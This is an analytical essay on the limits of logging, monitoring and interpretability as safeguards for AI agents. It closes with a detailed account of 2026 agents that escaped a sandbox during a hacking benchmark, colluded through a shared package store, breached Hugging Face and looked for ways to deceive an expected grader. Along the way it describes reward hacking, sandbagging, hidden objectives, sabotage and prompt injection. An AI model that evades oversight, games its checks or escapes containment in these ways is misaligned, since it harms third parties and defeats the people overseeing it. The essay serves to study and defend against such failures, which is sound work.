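# Limits of transparency and auditability as safeguards against failures of autonomous AI agents

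## What do transparency and auditability mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that has been given tools and permissions so that it can plan and take a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. Businesses use agents to write and test software, answer customers and update records. Because an agent acts on live systems, its mistakes can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person follows it.

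A common proposal for making agents safe is to make them transparent. An agent is transparent if true information is available about what it does, how it reasons, how it works inside and how its developers built it. It is auditable if someone else can reconstruct and check its conduct from records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises companies to log and monitor agents after deployment and to limit what the agents may do. How much the records and the limits each contribute to safety depends on the kind of failure.

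### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed list of an agent's parts. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names four: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, tools, and an environment. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and keeps track of its work. IMDA also counts memory and access controls. Six parts are enough here, and a small task shows what each one does. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database.

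- **Model:** the language model that reads the request and generates the plan and each next step.
- **Instructions:** the request itself, plus standing rules from the company, such as "treat two records with the same email address as duplicates".
- **Tools:** a program that runs database queries, and perhaps another that sends email.
- **Credentials:** the account under which the queries run, which may allow the agent only to read records or also to change and delete them.
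- **Memory:** notes from earlier runs, for instance that one sales office enters surnames first.
- **Environment:** the database, the systems that depend on it, and any files and websites within the agent's reach.

The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts. Anthropic describes this cycle as repeating until the task is complete or the agent needs an answer from a person. In the database task, the agent might query the structure of the customer table, count the records that share an email address, and plan to merge each pair and delete the older record. The first deletion fails because an unpaid invoice refers to that record. The agent reads the error, changes its plan to move invoices to the newer record before deleting the older one, and continues through several hundred pairs.

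Nobody wrote those steps in advance. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point out that errors can accumulate over such a loop and that some actions are irreversible. A step is also hard to judge by itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, treats harm as a property of the whole sequence of steps. For example, deleting a customer record is harmless only if the agent has already merged it correctly.

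### Actions, reasoning, internals and design

The agent's actions are the easiest thing to record. A trace is the step-by-step record of one run: its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. Its usefulness depends on how much detail it records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes each call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. From such a log, the company could tell that its agent had accessed the customer table 600 times, but not which customer records it had deleted.

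Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can expose the source of a mistake. IMDA reports that Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents on tasks that included applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. The logged reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to include everything it had received, which gave the testers something specific to correct. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict or detect an agent's conduct from its actions and chain of thought. However, IMDA cautions that the written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

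A model produces text by computing with numbers. Interpretability research explains the model's behaviour in terms of these internal computations. In probing, one such method, researchers test whether they can read a particular piece of information from the model's internal state. In the database task, a probe might in principle show that the model internally distinguishes two customers even though it treats them as one person in its written reasoning.

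Design and organisation are outside the run. They include the behaviour that developers rewarded in training, the reasons the database account has permission to delete, and the names of the people who may stop the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented stop option. On some enterprise platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

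### Who can see what

Products differ a good deal in what they show users. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they surveyed gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning, while another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. These counts are based on public documents and correspondence with developers, so the researchers may have missed some features.

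Even when a model's reasoning is visible, it may not be the original text. Anthropic's developer documentation says that its models display a summary of their reasoning and return the full version only in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about the older o3 and o4-mini models, also describes a policy of showing only summaries. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary. McCanna, writing on a personal blog, looked through the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer and found an encrypted signature where he expected the reasoning. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in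 gpt-oss* explains how operators of its open-weight model can handle the raw text, which the company's hosted models do not provide.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, usually knows more about the agent's surroundings. It sets the permissions, owns the database and can log what reaches it. It generally cannot inspect the underlying model, as Staufer and colleagues note of enterprise platforms. The platform's maker cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use the product. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history, and to restrict the agent's access to sensitive data if the supplier cannot provide them.

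A developer that trains its own model has the raw reasoning, the parameters and the training history, so it is best placed to study the internals of a closed model. But it may not know whether a deployer's customer database has a backup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* therefore divides logging between developers, who build the means to capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans, and deployers, who configure the logs for their own setting, protect them from tampering and add alerts.

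Outside auditors depend on what the other parties give them. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents, and no information about such testing for 23. Some laws now require companies to keep logs for high-risk systems, but that requirement alone does not give outsiders access to the logs.

### Transparency, explanation and auditability

In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use transparency as an umbrella term that includes interpretability, explanation and auditability. The three serve different people. An explanation gives the person affected a reason they can understand. For example, a customer whose account has vanished might be told, "we merged your record with a duplicate". That message is clear and may be true, but an auditor has no way to check it. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish a narrative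 that rationalises an outcome after the fact from an explanation that gives testable evidence of why the agent behaved as it did.

Auditability requires more of the record. Nian and colleagues write the verdict an auditor must reach as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, *r* the person or component responsible, and *σ* the guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. If the record cannot supply one of these elements, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

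In the database task, suppose that company policy requires a manager's approval before any deletion, but the log has no field for approvals. The auditor cannot determine whether the agent complied, and more log entries of the same kind would not help. Or suppose that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt at a mass deletion, and the agent then split the job into small batches that passed. If the log records only the successful deletions, the auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent evaded the rule or simply worked in batches from the start.

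A system can be transparent without being auditable if it displays the agent's actions live but keeps no record of them. It can also be auditable but closed to nearly everyone if it keeps a complete, digitally signed log that only the company's own inspectors may open.

### From a record to an intervention

Preventing a failure is different from detecting it, stopping it or learning from it. The company prevents wrongful deletions if it gives the agent's database account no permission to delete. If an alert sounds after forty deletions, the company has detected the failure, and somebody can then halt the run to stop the rest. If an engineer reads the trace a week later and rewrites the agent's instructions, the company has learned from the failure and may protect the next database.

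IMDA lists three uses for logs: intervening in real time, debugging after an incident and auditing at regular intervals. Only real-time intervention can stop a harm already under way. Nian and colleagues measure the delay between a violation and the moment an auditor establishes it, but they leave it out of their definition of auditability. A system can therefore be fully auditable by their definition even if the auditor establishes the violation long after the damage is done.

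For a record to avert the harm that it documents, five things have to happen in order:

1. Software records the event.
2. A person or a monitoring program reads the record.
3. The reader understands what the event means.
4. The reader judges it to be wrong.
5. Someone able to stop the agent does so before the harm is done.

If any step in the chain fails, the harm can go ahead. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). A nightly review, however good the reviewer, would also come too late to stop an agent that deletes several hundred records in a minute. IMDA's approach is to sort alerts by priority, so that low-priority ones wait for a scheduled review and serious ones may halt the agent until a person has looked.

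Some controls can prevent a failure without anyone reading a record of what the agent did. Nian and colleagues describe software that intercepts an action before it runs, checks it against policy, and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. This software also produces excellent records, which is why the literature often treats control and auditability together. But when the software automatically blocks a deletion, the block works even if nobody ever opens the log.

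### The assumption of full transparency

Full transparency is the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that overseers have complete and true records of an agent's actions, reasoning and internals. No deployed agent comes close to it, but the assumption helps separate two kinds of limit. A limit of practice arises when overseers can't see enough, as when the log omits a query or the developer withholds the agent's reasoning, and a better record would help. A limit of principle arises when overseers can see everything and the failure still happens. Complete records do not give them a correct standard for judging the agent's conduct, or the power to stop it.

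The database task can illustrate several terms that recur in the literature on such failures. An agent's specification consists of all the training rewards, instructions, tests and rules that define what it should do. Goal misspecification occurs when the specification rewards or permits conduct its designers did not want, as when the rule about shared email addresses leads the agent to merge a married couple into one customer. Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture. For example, the agent could bring the count of duplicates to zero by blanking the email fields used to calculate it.

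The action space is the set of actions an agent can take, given its tools, credentials and environment. It includes erasing the whole customer table if the account allows that, whether or not the task calls for it. Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the permissions its present task needs, which here might mean permission to flag duplicates but not delete them. The rule is especially important because of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a stranger could type "export all records to this address" into the comments box of a customer form, and the agent would read it while tidying the records.

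The example of the married couple shows why a complete record may not help. The trace contains every step of the merge, the chain of thought states the rule accurately, and a reviewer who checks the run against that rule will pass it.

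## How could transparency prevent failures?

A complete record could not have protected the married couple, because the company's rule was at fault. Other failures happen because someone who would have stepped in did not know about the problem. A developer may release a model without knowing that it learned to cheat during training, or a bank may process a payment without knowing that an agent sent it against its user's wishes. Advocates of transparency argue that this information can prevent harm in four ways. Developers can find a fault before they release an agent. Deployers can block a harmful action before the agent completes it. Companies will take more care if investigators can trace harm to them. Engineers who can reconstruct a failure can change the system so that it does not recur.

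### Finding a fault before release

The argument for looking inside models is that developers do not write their behaviour directly. A programmer writes what an ordinary program does, but the developer of a language model only sets the conditions of training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant, because the mechanisms that emerge are as hard to foresee as the plant's exact shape. He holds that many of the risks of AI follow from this opacity. Developers who cannot see why a model behaves as it does cannot rule out that it will do harm in a situation they never tested. Testing is least reliable for deception. Amodei likens it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him, since a deceptive model may behave well during the test.

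His remedy is interpretability good enough to serve as an "MRI for AI". By the time he wrote, researchers at Anthropic had found over 30 million features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Features are patterns of internal activity that match recognisable concepts. The researchers had also begun to trace how features affect one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which helps trigger one for Austin. Researchers can also adjust features. After they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

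The long-term aim is a scan that would very probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, or is vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards). Developers would scan a model, retrain it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

A scan can prevent a failure only if the fault is already in the model, the scan reveals it, the auditor recognises it as a fault, and the developer corrects it or holds the model back. Amodei acknowledged that scans could not yet reveal much. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million were a small fraction. He also thought that developers would have to combine even a complete list with their training methods to make use of it. Some faults also lie outside the model. Chan, Ezell and colleagues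 (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that testing before deployment does not account for what users and deployers do afterwards, such as connecting the model to new tools.

### The hidden-objective experiment

To learn whether auditors can detect a concealed fault, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), a red team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Four blue teams then had to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of them succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), and Amodei reports that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

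The experiment is the best evidence for auditing before release, because the auditors did not know the answer and could not rely on the model to tell them. Skilled people can evidently find a fault that a model has learned to conceal. But the blue teams knew there was a fault to find, and they studied only one model with one fault. Other faults may be harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, describes a later game in which auditors who had access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

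### What automated auditors found

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly from the same starting point. One agent, equipped with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data, found the hidden objective from the Marks experiment in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Success depended mainly on the interpretability tools and the search of the training data, so an auditor without access to either would have been at a serious disadvantage. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.

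A second agent wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of probing conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic used this third agent in the audit of Claude 4 before release.

Sheshadri and colleagues widened the test to 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). An investigator agent made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools, and could submit ten guesses per attempt.

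| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent questions the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes what a user would say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The tool fixes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
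| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal state to favour honest answers | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Tools that examine or alter the internals helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With models that had undergone the stronger training against confession, they lowered average success by three to four percentage points. Success depended heavily on the training method. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, and nobody knows which group future faulty models will resemble.

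Sometimes the investigator agent had the decisive clue and still missed the behaviour. In one of the models that hard-coded answers, an interpretability tool revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

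Laboratories have also audited models without deliberately implanted faults. Researchers used the auditing tool described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) to run 111 starting instructions on 14 frontier models, and elicited deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with misuse. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's public models in early summer 2025 for tendencies such as sycophancy and self-preservation. Such exercises can reveal real faults, but nobody can calculate how many they missed without a known set of faults to compare the results with.

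Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind test of a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. Using about 2,100 transcripts produced by an automated agent, the auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. The harmless models were unusually erratic, and the researchers believe that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the harmless models had behaved normally. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and a model that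 recognised the audit as a test might behave well until its release.

### Blocking an action under way

Chan and colleagues describe a program that monitors a deployed agent's actions as they happen, much as banks monitor for fraud. If the agent attempts an unusually large payment, for example, the program pauses the payment until the deployer confirms that the user approves. The program can do this without storing a log, which matters to businesses with confidential data. If it can also read the agent's chain of thought, it may detect a problem earlier, because the agent may write out a plan before acting on it.

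Monitoring several agents together can also detect problems that do not appear in any single agent's trace. If many sellers' agents raise their prices in step, they may be colluding, even though each increase looks ordinary on its own. Attaching an identifier to each request gives outsiders some protection too, because a bank or website can then recognise that it is dealing with an agent. The identifier may link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's permissions, goals and safety test results, and the bank could refuse agents that do not meet its security standards.

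Monitoring can prevent a failure only if the monitor sees the action before it takes effect and recognises the harm in time. Chan and colleagues therefore expect monitoring to work best for breaches of clear rules, such as limits on tools or leaks of sensitive information. They also describe an agent that hires staff for a company over a long period. If its choices are biased, each one may look reasonable on its own, and the worst effects may be apparent only from comparing many companies. Some agents have no deployer to monitor them, because users can download a model and run it on their own computers.

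### Making companies answer for harm

A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the chance of an incident from 20 to 5 percent. An incident costs the company $10 million if investigators trace it to the company, and nothing otherwise. If investigators always succeed, the safeguard saves an expected $1.5 million (0.15 × $10 million). It pays for itself only if they succeed more than two thirds of the time. Better records that raised their success rate from 50 to 90 percent would therefore make the safeguard worth its cost.

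Chan and colleagues describe how a regulator might use such records. After reports that an agent is running financial scams, the regulator could match the identifier in the transactions to an agent card, find the deployer, and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. Amodei would put gentler pressure on developers by requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models, so that outsiders could see which companies behave more responsibly.

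The company that keeps an agent's log is often the one with the most to lose from what it records. Several proposals from 2026 use hash chains to make tampering detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the company later rewrites entry 40, that entry's new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The company could recompute all the later hashes to hide the change, so the system regularly publishes a combined hash on a public blockchain, where the company cannot replace it. In tests on simulated logs of 10,000 events, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. Publishing one combined hash for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain network.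 *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) combines a similar chain with a digital signature on each record, so that an intruder who takes over the log store cannot remove entries without detection.

A hash chain protects only what reaches the log. If an agent acts through a route that bypasses the recorder, the action is missing from the chain but the chain stays intact, a limit that *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges. Records from separate sources can help to expose such gaps. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the hypothetical example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. Under the firm's policy, an email with an attachment needs prior permission from an authorisation server. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation in the chat window and the mail server's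 log confirms delivery, but the authorisation server has no record of permission. If the authorisation server's log is complete, that single email refutes the claim. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every such email to a permission. Even then, the logs would not show what the person who gave permission understood or who was legally responsible.

Attribution deters only harm that a company could have foreseen and that somebody will make it pay for. It has little effect on a developer who took reasonable care and still did not know about the fault.

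### Learning from failures

Aircraft flight recorders can help prevent later crashes, though not the ones they record. Investigators use the data to work out why an aircraft crashed, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators can then change the aircraft, the training or the rules. *Agent Flight Recorder* applies this idea to AI agents. For each action, the system records what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, whether a person approved, which command ran and what changed, along with the origin of the data, the software and the request. If an agent deleted a live database, investigators could find out whether a policy check was missing or had wrongly allowed the deletion, two causes that need different fixes.

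A structured record also makes relevant entries faster to find. In one simulated incident, a text search of a plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A query of the structured record returned only the relevant entry. However, the researchers designed both the incident and the queries, and a mature commercial logging system might have done better than the plain log.

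Proposals differ on whether the record should include the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* includes it, along with how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because the form of the reasoning varies between models, it may contain private material, and some providers may prohibit logging it. Without the reasoning, an investigator would know what the agent proposed but would have to infer why.

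Learning from a failure can prevent only later ones, so it suits harms that people can tolerate once. It also works only if the next failure resembles the last and the lesson reaches everyone who runs a similar agent. Chan and colleagues note that agents built on the same model may have the same weaknesses, so one correction to the model could protect many deployments. But one fault could also do damage in many places before anyone learns from it. Companies replace models far more often than airlines replace aircraft, so what engineers learn about one model may not hold for its successor.

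### Is visibility enough?

Defenders of transparency and most of its critics agree that nobody can check the other safeguards without records. A company that forbids its agent to delete customer data needs evidence that the restriction held. An agent's configuration can show what it could do, as Zhao observes, but only a record of the run shows what it did. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) extends the point to public policy, where information about agents helps show whether a strategy for governing them works.

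In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) call audit trails necessary but not sufficient for human oversight. The overseer also needs the power to intervene, the authority to use it and procedures to follow. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) likewise combine auditability with other layers of defence, such as limits on what agents can reach. They expect the combination to be robust if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. Measures that all rely on one log do not meet that condition, because both the investigators who would assign blame and the engineers who would learn from the failure would miss any action that bypasses the log.

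A stronger and more controversial claim is that visibility itself prevents failures. Amodei comes close to it when he calls many of the risks "ultimately consequences of this opacity". One argument for the claim is that the people who build and run agents seldom want them to fail, so they have good reason to correct the faults they know about. But in all four routes, somebody or something still has to act on the information. In the sabotage test, the transcripts already contained the evidence against all three saboteurs, and two of them would have passed if a person had read only the agent's report. The disagreement is therefore about how often a lack of information is the only obstacle to preventing a failure.

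## Did visible evidence stop the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, and the agents had written their intentions in plain language. The incident is therefore a good test of whether people act on visible evidence in time.

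Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They concentrated on what the agents did between July 7 and 13 and did not assess how OpenAI responded, so the dates of OpenAI's decisions rest mainly on the company's own account.

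### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent proves it has exploited the flaw by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off safeguards it applies to its products. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents.

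The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal store of software packages. The agents all used the same store, and many used the same credentials.

Nearly all the attackers ran on one of two models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers with more safeguards.

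### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began in training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through the package store and failed, but it left a file there. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The shared credentials already let the agents write to the store, so they did not need to exploit any flaw.

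By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store's software to reach the internet, with some help from information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the board and saw instances of disallowed internet access. The company does not describe any response.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to unusual scanning of the internal network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

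The agents' traffic overloaded the store, which failed late on July 4. Responders investigated on July 5 and found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had blocked the routes they knew about, removed the shared credentials from new research work and brought a fresh copy of the store online, which erased the message board. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise that the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7.

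### The breach and its end

OpenAI's researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents. Shortly after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents reached the public internet again, through a different flaw in the store. By that evening they had also set up new message boards. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board by July 13.

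On July 10, an agent found the credentials of several Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, agents obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. About 700 agents took part. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

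OpenAI's staff did not detect the attack while it was happening. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended them, but could not identify it. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 at 12:03, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research infrastructure, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a store OpenAI kept with a cloud provider. The responders did not connect any of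 this with Hugging Face until July 20, when they found its credentials among files the agents had saved.

### Where each warning was lost

The warnings failed at different steps of the chain that leads from a record to an intervention.

| Date | What was visible | What followed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Use of the message board and disallowed internet access | Training and evaluations continued | Judgement or action; OpenAI does not say which |
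| June 27 | Network scanning, which staff traced to agents sharing a message board | On-call staff let the run continue | Judgement |
| July 5 | Administrator-level compromise of the package store | Staff repaired the store, and evaluations resumed two days later | Understanding |
| July 8–13 | The agents' written reasoning and messages | OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19 | Reading |
| July 19 | Suspicious activity in OpenAI's infrastructure | Staff began to stop the runs within six hours | Timing: the breach had ended six days earlier |

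The alert of June 27 is the strongest evidence that visibility was not enough. The responders had correctly worked out that agents were communicating with one another and probing the network, and they had two weeks to act before the breach. It is unknown why the on-call staff let the run continue. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticises the company's report for containing essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have thought that scanning a network was unremarkable in a test of hacking ability. If so, they needed a clearer rule about which targets were out of bounds, and a more detailed log would not have provided one.

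On July 5, the responders saw a compromised server and treated it as a break-in. They removed the intruders' access, fixed the flaw and told the software's maker about it. These were sensible steps, but the agents still had the same tasks and still shared a package store, and new agents soon found another flaw. Eight days earlier, colleagues had identified the message board that would have helped to explain the break-in, but the people who needed this information did not recognise its importance.

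A lack of monitoring explains the failure of July 8 to 13. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The transcripts existed, but OpenAI's program for monitoring agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not research runs like these.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. California sued the company in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. No court has yet tested the allegation. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them matters for transparency, because better visibility can help people who miss a warning but not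 people who see it and carry on.

### Impossible tasks and shared credentials

Many of the agents had a task that they could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym requires an agent to use one particular flaw, and in some tasks that flaw does not give access to the flag. The benchmark's developers did not intend this. They estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible for this reason, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI used a different measure and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) that no model had ever answered correctly.

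Those 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). The transcripts support the idea that impossible tasks caused the attack, though the figure alone does not prove it, since agents would probably ask for help with whatever they found hardest. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its assigned flaw could never reveal the flag, and its first message asked other agents for ideas. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to use the board. An agent that cannot succeed and rarely gives up has a long time to try other methods, which training had sometimes rewarded.

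Removing the impossible tasks would probably have taken away much of the pressure to cheat, without anyone having to watch the agents. But this would not have been simple, because a benchmark needs hard tasks, and a task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible.

Within hours of starting the main board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the assigned flaw. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to inspect their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no such grader.

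Hundreds of agents responded to the expected inspection by looking for ways to deceive the inspector instead of refraining from cheating, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers, and 97 of them expressed interest in the grader or its code. This was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications closely. OpenAI, in its own account, puts more weight on the search for solutions.

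The shared credentials made it easy for the agents to cooperate. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but the account they used to install software also let them leave files where other agents would find them. On June 26, agents used the same credentials as a starting point for gaining administrator access. Shared credentials also make an access log less informative, because the account name alone does not identify which agent acted.

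Agents continued to communicate after the credentials were removed in July. The rebuilt store still did not separate its users, and agents found a way to leave messages using only the permissions needed to install packages. Separate stores, or a store that kept each agent's activity private, would have closed this channel whether or not anyone was reading the logs.

### What the records made possible afterwards

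The records were much more useful after the attack was over. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and had also seen the name of OpenAI's package store and an outside account that the agents had used. The two companies compared their evidence and identified the source of the attack within about a day of OpenAI's alert. Advocates of auditability hope for this kind of attribution, but it depended on both companies having kept records and being willing to share them.

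The records helped OpenAI learn from the failure. It also went back through the reasoning in its earlier training runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent during runs that contributed to the research model. The company says it has since isolated its research systems more strictly, widened its monitoring and set rules for when staff must pause a run.

Reading the records took a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. In six days at OpenAI's offices, they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing to run AI agents that searched the material. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, so the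 investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

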